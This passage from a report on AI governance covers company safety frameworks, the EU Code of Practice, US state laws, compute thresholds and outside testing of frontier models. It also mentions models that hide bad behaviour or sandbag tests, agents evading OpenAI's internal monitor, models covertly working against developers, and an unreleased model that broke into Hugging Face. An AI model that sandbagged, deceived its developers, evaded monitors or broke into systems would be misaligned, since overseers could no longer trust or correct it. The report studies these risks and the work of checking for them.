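Zhu measured how the frameworks changed, not how good they were at the start. SaferAI, an organization that rates AI companies' risk management, graded the same twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It used 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave equal weight to identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, for the version before its February 2026 rewrite. OpenAI scored 33%, followed by G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA each 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%.

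Low scores against the standards of much older industries are not surprising, so it is more useful to compare the companies with one another. A company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The low scores therefore cannot all be due to standards that demand provisions no AI company would accept. The gap was widest for governance, where the best provisions together would score 75% and the median was 20%. Committees and audits need no new science, so technical difficulty does not justify leaving them out. However, 16 of the 65 best provisions came from companies outside the five that SaferAI considers the leading developers. A company with less capable models can promise more because it is less likely to have to act on the promise.

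The companies also scored poorly on deciding how much risk is acceptable, the part of a threshold that depends least on technical experience. None scored above 22% for setting a risk tolerance, and none stated one as a probability combined with a severity. xAI nearly specified a severity by focusing on events that would kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but it gave no probability. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, at least ten times xAI's figure, and neither company published a reason for its number. SaferAI also found almost no evidence that the companies had consulted regulators or the public about their tolerance.

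The grades involve judgment. For example, SaferAI reports that no company sets a measurable threshold for its safeguards, although xAI's limit on how often its models may answer dangerous questions looks like one. SaferAI also graded whether a framework contained a commitment without assessing the commitment's quality, so a company could score well with a precise threshold set much too high.

### xAI and Google DeepMind, before and after

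xAI (2025), which makes the Grok models, published a draft framework in February 2025 with example limits on test scores. One was 15% on a virology test, where the best models of the time scored about 35%. Another was 30% on a set of hacking challenges, where the leading score was also 35%. xAI wrote that safeguards would be adequate only if Grok's scores stayed within the limits, but presented the figures as placeholders that it would settle later.

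In its August framework, xAI (2025) replaced these limits with two others. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. SaferAI notes that Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's hacking limit. The timing suggests that xAI dropped the draft limits because they had become inconvenient, but there are two reasons for doubt. The limits were never in force, and they did not cleanly measure a model's abilities, since a model could have met them by refusing to answer.

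The August version also made other promises less firm. In the draft, xAI said it "would immediately notify" the police of an imminent catastrophe and would shut down a system that made one materially more likely. In August it wrote that it "may" do these things, and it dropped its promise to have outside experts attack its safeguards. But it also described five steps toward a biological or chemical weapon at which filters would block the model's help, which it had worked out with outside bodies including RAND and the US standards institute, NIST. SaferAI considered this description the best of its kind in any framework. Zhu counted 17 weakenings and 10 strengthenings in the revision.

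A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, called the two August limits "near-meaningless" because meeting them is little evidence that a model is safe. In June 2026, xAI replaced the limit on lying with a general test of whether each risk is acceptable, as part of a framework that follows the EU's code of practice (xAI, 2026). Zhu counts this as a weakening. The new framework is harder to check, but the old limit allowed a model to lie 49% of the time, so it cannot have offered much protection.

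Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision made similar changes. It merged two cybersecurity thresholds into one and replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". It also allowed the company to consider marginal risk relative to competitors when deciding on release. The change to the threshold for weapons of mass destruction is harder to judge. The old threshold referred to specific kinds of help, such as scientific protocols with both peaceful and military uses. According to METR, a model now crosses the threshold if it helps attackers with few or moderate resources enough to cause additional "expected harm at severe scale". SaferAI lowered the company's score because of the lost precision. But expected harm combines probability with severity, which is closer to the risk thresholds that Koessler and colleagues prefer. The new threshold would have been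 an improvement if it had included a number.

The revised framework also covers harmful manipulation, a risk close to the persuasion category that OpenAI had stopped tracking five months earlier. Practitioners at two leading companies therefore disagreed about whether a framework should cover such a risk, which is hard to explain if practitioners always favor the option that requires less work.

### Whether weaker wording is evidence of bias

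A company can weaken the wording of its framework without changing what it does, or promise something and not do it. SaferAI reports, for example, that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual safety report, although it had committed to sharing its test results. Weaker wording matters even if practice stays the same, because employees, auditors and courts have less to hold the company to.

The direction of a revision is also weak evidence of whether a threshold is now in the right place. The hygienists' committee tightened more than 200 of its chemical limits over about 20 years, but those limits had started out too loose, and companies had strongly influenced many of them. The first AI frameworks may have started out too strict in places, since the people who wrote them were guessing about abilities that no model yet had. Better-informed people with no stake in the outcome might have relaxed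 some of the same promises.

Zhu also counts all commitments equally. Microsoft's decision to discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six counts as one weakening, and so does Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause. Showing bias would require evidence that companies weakened burdensome promises more than easy ones, or that they did so shortly before a release. The economists who studied German banks could make such a comparison because some loans counted toward capital and others did not. Nobody has yet sorted Zhu's 306 changes by how much each commitment would have burdened the company.

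There is also no set of frameworks written by outsiders to compare with the companies' own. The closest is G42's, which SaferAI helped to write. G42 promises yearly outside audits and has a dedicated risk committee, and it scored 38% for governance, second only to Anthropic. But it scored just 7% for setting a risk tolerance, the same as Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. This is one company, which still decided what to adopt, and SaferAI graded a framework it had helped to write. The scores suggest that outside help can improve how a company supervises its decisions without defining how much risk is acceptable.

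## Who shaped the EU Code of Practice and the laws that rely on company frameworks

The European Union gave outsiders a much larger role than SaferAI had at G42. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm to public safety, fundamental rights or society. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the Act does not make clear what developers must do in practice. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies that detail. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign.

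### Independent drafters and separate meetings for developers

To draft the Code, the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, appointed 13 experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the office chose them for their expertise, experience and independence, including a lack of financial interests. Nine of them wrote the safety chapter. Matthias Samwald led the group on risk assessment, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the one on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the one on companies' internal governance.

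Two of the vice-chairs, Marta Ziosi and Markus Anderljung, had a research interest in who should set thresholds. In 2024, Anderljung, Koessler and Schuett argued that regulators have the most legitimacy to set limits on risk. If the Code favored the companies, it did so even though some of its drafters had already considered having regulators set the limits.

The opening consultation on the Code drew 427 submissions, and a survey on the first draft drew 354. Companies that develop general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) dates one to October 23, 2024, three weeks before the first draft was published. The second draft followed in December and the third in March 2025. The final version was published on July 10, more than two months after the legal deadline.

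### Who decides which risks are unacceptable

In every version of the Code, companies define their own risk tiers. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) required a company to sort dangerous capabilities into tiers of severity, with at least one tier where the risk would be intolerable without safeguards. The drafters had not settled what the tiers should be and asked readers whether a standard or consensus was forming, which left open the possibility of common tiers for all companies.

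The second draft moved a little toward a publicly set limit. Each company still chose and justified its own unacceptable tier, but where possible it was to use a fixed scale that allowed comparison with other companies. It was also to follow any guidance from the AI Office, including on "the choice of unacceptable level of risk", so the AI Office could in effect have set the limit. The second draft also closed a loophole that would have let a company that had met its own conditions for stopping resume by presenting a cost-benefit analysis. The company now had to show that its safeguards kept the risk below the unacceptable level.

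In the first draft of the Code of Practice, companies had to specify when a decision to develop or release a model "will have input or require authorisation from external actors", such as the AI Office. The drafters made clear in the second draft that a company needed neither input nor authorization and only had to disclose whether it would seek them. They also dropped a rule that the safety report sent to the AI Office must match the one the company used internally. Some respondents had called the rule onerous and warned that legal departments might start vetting staff research on risk.

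The drafters attributed both changes to feedback but did not identify who gave it. The objection to matching reports sounds like it came from a company that would have to comply, though an independent lawyer could also have made it. The warning about legal departments is a good example of what practitioners can contribute, because an outsider might not have foreseen that a disclosure rule could discourage the research it was meant to reveal.

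Lexis+, a legal information service, reported that a later draft asked companies to define the criteria they would use to judge whether safeguards had made a risk acceptable. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* welcomed the measure on acceptance criteria in its comments on the third draft because it would make release decisions more transparent. The final Code keeps this approach but drops the second draft's call for a comparable scale. A company defines measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, adds a safety margin, explains why the tiers keep risk acceptable, and goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable.

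A coalition that included the AI researcher Stuart Russell had asked for a common limit. According to Pulse Z, a European news site, its letter asked for mandatory independent checks and for clear levels beyond which a model would be too dangerous to use. The final Code requires independent evaluation, with exceptions, but leaves each company to set its own danger levels.

Companies could set their own thresholds from the start, so lobbying over the later drafts cannot explain why the Code lets them. A likelier explanation is that companies had acted before the drafters did. The Act told the drafters to take account of international approaches, and their first draft cited existing best practices, the developers' workshop and the commitments companies had made in Seoul to set their own thresholds. By late 2024, the only thresholds in wide use were those written by developers. Disinterested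 drafters might have made the same choice, because they had nine months to write the Code and no agreed method for translating a tolerable level of risk into a capability threshold.

### The charge of privileged access

The most detailed criticism of the process comes from *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl that drew on confidential lobbying papers and interviews with insiders. The reported list of invitees to the developers' workshops included fifteen American companies, nearly half the total. About 350 other organizations could not attend, and sources said they never received the promised minutes. In their own meetings, these organizations could submit and vote on questions through an online platform but could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got a dedicated workshop only after the third draft,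 when, according to one participant, the organizers told them that only minor changes were possible.

Google had made the opposite complaint to the Commission, that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. Google was right about the numbers, but a few companies with direct access to the drafters can have more influence than hundreds of organizations voting on questions.

The investigation also traced one change to requests from Google and Microsoft. The second draft required companies to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. Both companies argued, in identical wording, that this assessment should be optional, and the third draft made it optional. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported that members of the European Parliament accused the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law.

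This is better evidence of influence than anything in the public record about the unacceptable tier, because the change matches the companies' request in both content and timing. It still does not prove that the request caused the change. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) attributed the change to a narrow reading of the Act, under which a systemic risk must arise from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination does not fit that reading, because much weaker models can discriminate too. The drafters could have reached that reading themselves, or the companies could have persuaded them of it.

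The final Code requires signatories to cover harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from its framework three months earlier, so the drafters did not simply adopt the companies' own lists of risks either. Google DeepMind added that risk to its framework in September 2025, soon after Google signed the Code. The addition may therefore reflect the Code more than a disagreement among practitioners about which risks matter.

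The Commission rejected the charge of privileged access. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that "No one received any 'structural favouring'" and that all participants had used the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Code's second draft, which lists workshops for providers as a feature of the process. A better defense is that developers are the ones who have to carry out the Code. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society at all.

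When the final text came out, the chairs of the safety chapter wrote that they had used feedback from developers, civil society and independent experts, had made difficult trade-offs under legal constraints, and believed the result to be the best framework of its kind in the world. Their account does not settle whether developers' access gave them too much influence. Near the end of the drafting process, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) had accused the Commission, not the chairs, of giving a few leading American companies privileged access, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*.

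Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that campaigners also planned to tell the European Ombudsman that the consulting firms supporting the drafting had conflicts of interest. One of the firms, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while working on the Code. But insiders described the consultants' work as organizing meetings and summarizing comments. A biased summary could have affected what the drafters learned, though nobody has published an example of one.

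Equal access to meetings would not have removed all of industry's advantages. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reported that even people who praised the process as inclusive thought its speed and technical difficulty kept some participants out. Many civil society groups had only one or two people to follow the whole process. There was a similar imbalance in American bank regulation after the 2008 crisis, when few consumer groups could keep up with the detailed rulemaking.

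### How California and New York enforce company frameworks

American state legislators required developers to publish and follow their own frameworks, rather than drafting model safety rules of this kind themselves. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. Its fullest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must each publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

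The legislature defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapons attack. Elected officials decided how severe a harm must be, but they set no maximum probability and left the capability thresholds to developers.

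A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Suppose one company promises to restrict any model that raises novices' success rate on a weapons task by at least 10 percentage points, while another promises to act if the increase is "significant". If both release an unrestricted model that raises the rate by 15 points, the danger is the same, but the state has a clear case against the first company and a much weaker one against the second.

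The law thus gives companies a reason to write vaguer thresholds. This could explain Zhu's finding that companies removed numbers from their frameworks, though Google DeepMind removed its figure before the law took effect. Less than eight weeks after California began requiring developers to follow their frameworks, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. But Karnofsky had begun pushing for the change well before SB 53 passed, so the timing alone is weak evidence that Anthropic was avoiding liability.

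SB 53 also makes it harder for companies to abandon a promise quietly. They must publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. As the comparison of framework revisions showed, a published justification can still leave many changes unexplained. But a company that ignores a threshold that is still in its framework now risks a penalty as well as criticism.

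The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A company could have followed its own framework and still broken the law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after she and legislators agreed to remove the ban and bring the text close to California's. The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

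The outcome suited industry groups, which had opposed the stricter bill. Hochul presented the amended law as a common benchmark with California, and even a governor with no sympathy for the companies might have wanted to avoid conflicting state rules. But the amendment removed the only provision that would have had someone other than the developer decide whether a risk was acceptable.

The European arrangement is stronger in this respect because a developer's duty to reduce systemic risk comes from the AI Act itself. The AI Office could therefore, in principle, conclude that a company's threshold was too lax even if the company had followed it. But the office may have little basis for doing so without people who can challenge the company's technical reasoning. The chairs recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 staff and warned that nobody there had the job of tracking developments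 at the frontier.

### Compute thresholds and the objections to them

Lawmakers set one kind of threshold themselves, for training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. California and New York set their compute thresholds at 10^26.

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text:

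compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but below the American one.

These figures determine which developers have duties, not which capabilities are dangerous. Their advantage is that they leave practitioners little room for judgment. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, an inspector can check it against records, and the answer does not depend on how hard anyone tried to draw out the model's abilities. The fixed risk weights in the first Basel agreement had similar strengths and were similarly crude.

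Practitioners have objected that compute thresholds are crude. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in a 2024 paper on the limits of these thresholds that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. That year, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, he warned that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might prove as dangerous.

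Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a fixed compute threshold goes out of date because algorithms improve so quickly that each ability soon takes much less compute to reproduce. Even if efficiency rose only fourfold a year, a developer could match a 10^26 model two years later with about 6 × 10^24 operations, below both thresholds. Ball adds that many thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from reinforcement learning after the main training run.

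A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. The chairs of the EU safety chapter wrote the chapter for 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the figure and to consider measures based on capability. The companies had an interest in a narrower definition, and one expert Wei and colleagues interviewed for the study described below cited attempts to raise the compute threshold as an example of industry trying to weaken the AI Act. But the independent chairs also wanted the figure revised, so a request to raise it is not by itself a sign of bias.

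The objection is sound as a matter of measurement, but if lawmakers replaced compute with capability, practitioners would gain influence over which models the law covers as well as over what happens to them. Ball proposes regulating companies instead of individual models, including all of their models and internal practices. California's revenue test is a step in that direction, and a company cannot avoid it by training a model more efficiently.

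### What studies of influence can show

The drafting history of one code is not enough to show how common industry influence is. For a broader study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with policy experts in government, research and civil society. Most interviewees were American, and the researchers contacted nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They gave interviewees a table of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most.

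The final list had 15 mechanisms of industry influence. In 15 of the interviews, experts identified agenda-setting, in which industry decides which problems and solutions officials consider, or sets the default standards and measurements. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academics in ten, control over information in nine, and deliberate obstruction of procedure in only one. In most interviews, experts feared that influence would produce weak rules or none, and in only three did they discuss companies using regulation against competitors.

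One former congressional staffer said that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up. SB 53, passed the following year, fits that description fairly well. The EU Code's reliance on company frameworks also resembles agenda-setting, since companies had established the standard format before officials began drafting.

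The interviews by Wei and colleagues show what informed people believed, not how much any mechanism changed a rule. The sample was small and included no current practitioners at the main developers, who might have described the same meetings differently. Showing people a list of mechanisms can also prompt them to mention those on it. The interviewees suggested 14 different goals for regulation, so they had no shared standard for judging whether an outcome was against the public interest. Most did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warned against that conclusion.

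Birhane and colleagues (2026) used press coverage instead and identified 27 mechanisms in 100 news articles. Their list is useful for knowing what to look for but is a poor guide to how often each mechanism occurs, because journalists tend to report conflict and scandal more than an official's quiet reliance on a company's technical advice. A report that a company tried to influence a rule also doesn't show what the rule would have been otherwise.

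Wagner's theory of information capture predicts that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companies' written comments contain more of this material than other people's. The study covers 40 American federal proposals and requests for information about AI. The researchers kept 2,664 of 13,698 comments after removing short submissions, near-duplicates and unreadable files. They then used an AI model to extract the sources that each comment cited. In a test against comments that people had labeled, the model found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on their format.

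Tran and colleagues found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters after accounting for comment length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources than businesses did. The researchers found little support for the view that public comments alone give industry control over regulators' information.

This counts against one version of the theory, but not against the kind of influence most relevant to thresholds. Practitioners' main asset is unpublished experience, so a company can make an influential claim about what is feasible without citing anything. The chemical industry's unpublished letters to the hygienists' committee would have scored poorly on a citation count. The study also covers only the channel that is public and open to everyone, which leaves out private meetings and the developers' workshops in Brussels.

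An agency's reference to a comment does not show that the comment changed the rule. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis by Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text. Officials sometimes cite a comment only to explain why they rejected it. A better test of influence would check every request, including those that failed, against later changes to the text, and compare how often companies and other participants succeeded. Corporate Europe Observatory matched a few successful requests to later changes, which cannot establish a success rate.

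### Whether a central regulator would resist capture

Giving the decision to a government agency might not solve the problem. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that legislators who rush to protect the public from AI may expose the public to regulatory capture, a subtler and longer-lasting danger. AI regulation is especially vulnerable to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Ball, a former fellow at the free-market Mercatus Center and at Fathom, an AI governance organization, also thinks a central regulator would be open to capture and too slow to keep up with the technology.

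He proposes that governments authorize several private bodies to set standards and certify developers. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that met a body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing their models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance, so a mistake or a captured official at one would not determine the rules for the whole industry.

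The record of American bank supervision supports the concern about a single regulator, but it also includes the Office of Thrift Supervision, which seems to have competed for fee-paying institutions by being lax. Private certifiers would have a similar incentive if developers could choose among them. Ball recognizes the danger of a race to the bottom and includes safeguards, with government overseeing the certifiers. Officials would then need enough technical knowledge to recognize when a certifier had become too lenient, and much of that knowledge would still come from the companies.

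## What inside experience adds and how far outside testers can replace it

How far outsiders could replace practitioners depends on what practitioners know and how much of it others could learn if companies let them.

### What practitioners know

Practitioners' most valuable skill is getting a model to perform as well as it can, because a weak tester makes a dangerous model look safe. Suppose the threshold is solving 30% of a set of hacking tasks. A team that knows the model well gets it to solve 40%, while a team new to it gets only 20%. The second team would honestly report that the model was below the threshold. Replacing insiders with less skilled outsiders could therefore have the same effect as loosening the threshold.

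Some tests are also too demanding for most outsiders to run. When OpenAI launched gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain it to reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity. As OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), finding out required large experiments to make the model as dangerous as possible, and few organizations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to run them. OpenAI ran the experiments itself and asked outside assessors to review its methods and results. It changed the final procedure in response to their feedback and published its reasons for rejecting the recommendations it did not adopt. This was a sensible division of work, although OpenAI still decided which recommendations to follow.

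Practitioners can also watch a model during training. If a model has learned to hide bad behavior, the training records may show that the behavior was rewarded, even though tests of the finished model may miss it. The model's written reasoning is also useful evidence, and OpenAI let several outside organizations read GPT-5's reasoning before release to look for signs that it was deliberately underperforming on tests.

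Finally, practitioners know how safeguards fail and what resources they require. Outsiders could hardly have worked out from published information that OpenAI's new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power needed to run a model. But claims about resource requirements are also the hardest for outsiders to check.

Much of this advantage comes from access rather than experience, and a company can share access quickly if it wants to. Practitioners also miss things. OpenAI's own scientists underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published by METR in October 2026, reports that two researchers, one from METR and one from the safety organization Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents and found several ways for an agent to evade it.

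### What their experience leaves out

Knowing a model well does not tell a practitioner how real biological or cyber attacks succeed. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI therefore asked biologists and other experts to try their own scenarios on a version of the model that answers harmful requests. The experts then rated how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. Their ratings are better than software engineers' guesses, but the experts still had to guess what a novice would manage to do.

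Researchers can also observe novices directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. Test scores could not have shown this, because a model may answer questions about laboratory work very well without enabling a beginner to do it.

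The trial also shows that outside evidence does not always favor stricter thresholds. Several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices. The trial suggests that those companies may have been more cautious than the risk from novices required.

However, a trial of this size could easily miss a real effect. Suppose a model tripled novices' chance of success, from 5% to 15%. With about 76 people in each group, the trial would have only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The models were also more than half a year old when Hong and colleagues published, and newer ones are much more capable. The result therefore helps calibrate what test scores mean, but it cannot show that a current model is safe.

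Even a perfect trial would not show how many people want to carry out an attack or how much risk the public should bear. Someone who has spent ten years training models has no special authority on how much risk is acceptable, although she may know better than most people what society would give up by delaying a model.

### What experts think about who should decide

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, researchers at GovAI, the OECD and the University of Oxford asked experts who should set thresholds (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025). They invited 379 people in the autumn of 2024, and 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were AI researchers, including some at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Among respondents who gave a sector, academia, government, business and civil society each made up between a fifth and just over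 a quarter.

Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They most strongly rejected having AI companies alone set thresholds, with an average of −1.43. They also opposed having companies set them for now and governments take over later (−1.03), and leaned against having governments alone set them (−0.42). They agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). But almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical, so the vague wording in companies' frameworks does not go against any clear expert consensus.

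Schuett and colleagues also compared private-sector respondents with everyone else. These were the largest differences they reported.

| Statement | Private sector | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Use training compute to identify systems that need more scrutiny | −0.17 | 0.79 |
| Set separate thresholds for models with downloadable weights | −0.42 | 0.52 |
| Companies should tell an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 |
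| The limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 0.67 | 1.45 |
| Base capability thresholds on risk thresholds | −0.08 | 0.70 |

We would expect the difference over notifying a public body if working in industry made people less keen on outside oversight, although private-sector respondents still favored notification on average. The difference over tests is harder to interpret. People in industry may have more faith in current tests because they understand them better, or because their industry designed many of them.

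These results do not show whether answers differed by employer. "Private sector" can include someone at a law firm or a bank as well as someone at OpenAI, whose interests may be quite different. The published averages are exactly what 12 private-sector respondents and 33 others would produce, so the comparison may depend on about a dozen people. Schuett had also helped write the 2024 proposal that companies should derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. Private-sector respondents were, on average, neutral about that idea.

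### The British test of Astra

Outsiders were able to check a company's judgment when the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the two OpenAI models that the company had rated Critical for cybersecurity. The institute had built a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, building the network took five months, with help from a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

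On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had compromised the network without human help in every completed run, 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models met the Critical threshold.

OpenAI had rated Sol at High, one level below the Astra models, and the institute's results were consistent with that rating too. This makes them a better check on OpenAI than agreement about the Astra models alone, because an outsider who confirms a danger the developer has already reported does not learn whether the developer would overlook or deny one. Results from one network are not enough to prove that Sol lacked Critical abilities, but OpenAI seems to have drawn the line between these models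 in a reasonable place.

The institute could not have run this test on the public product. From November 10 to 13, it worked with an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards switched off. After spending months building the test, the outside team needed only those four days of access to check one of the most important ratings any AI company has made. For this kind of capability, practitioners seem to have an advantage mostly because they have access to the model.

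The test had weaknesses. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular, another outside tester, was more reserved, concluding in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not succeeded against fully hardened targets. OpenAI defines Critical by success against "hardened" systems, so whether Irregular's result counts against the rating depends on how hardened a target must be. Independent testers can measure what a model does, but they still have to interpret the company's wording.

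The institute also tested only capability, with the safeguards switched off. OpenAI released Astra because it judged those safeguards sufficient, and the institute's test could not check that judgment. The outside experts were also no better at forecasting than OpenAI's scientists had been in July. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the experts had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

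### OpenAI's embedded assessments

Assessors need deeper access to check safeguards, because they have to see how a company trains and monitors its models. In September 2026, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organizations whose staff would work with the company.

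- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months.
- **METR** will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.
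- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks assessing how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will analyze models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

None of the four will set thresholds, but their findings matter for them because OpenAI's decisions to continue training or release a model depend on whether its safeguards work.

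Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee.

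The restriction on internal models leaves a serious gap. An unreleased model broke into Hugging Face in July, and if Transluce tested a model like that one, the public would not learn what it found under these terms. The committee would know and could press OpenAI to act, but it is part of the foundation's board.

Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information but not remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

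OpenAI's protocols also cover disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which usually require people to wait before moving between an assessor and the organization it assesses. For the Transluce pilot, OpenAI must approve each member of the embedded team and can screen them for conflicts. A company has good reason to check people who will see its secrets, especially for ties to competitors. But outsiders worry more about ties to OpenAI itself, which OpenAI is badly placed to judge. Goodfire is the hardest case. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which suggests it values its independence.

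Critics think OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

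These limits matter because some of what practitioners know is not written down. An engineer may suspect that a monitor is unreliable long before anyone has tested it, and an assessor who reads only the official documents will not learn of that suspicion. Still, the terms for outside assessors have improved. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, assessors needed its written approval before publishing research, and the terms of the agreement were confidential. Apollo and Transluce can now tell readers what OpenAI withheld.

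### The dismissal of three safety researchers

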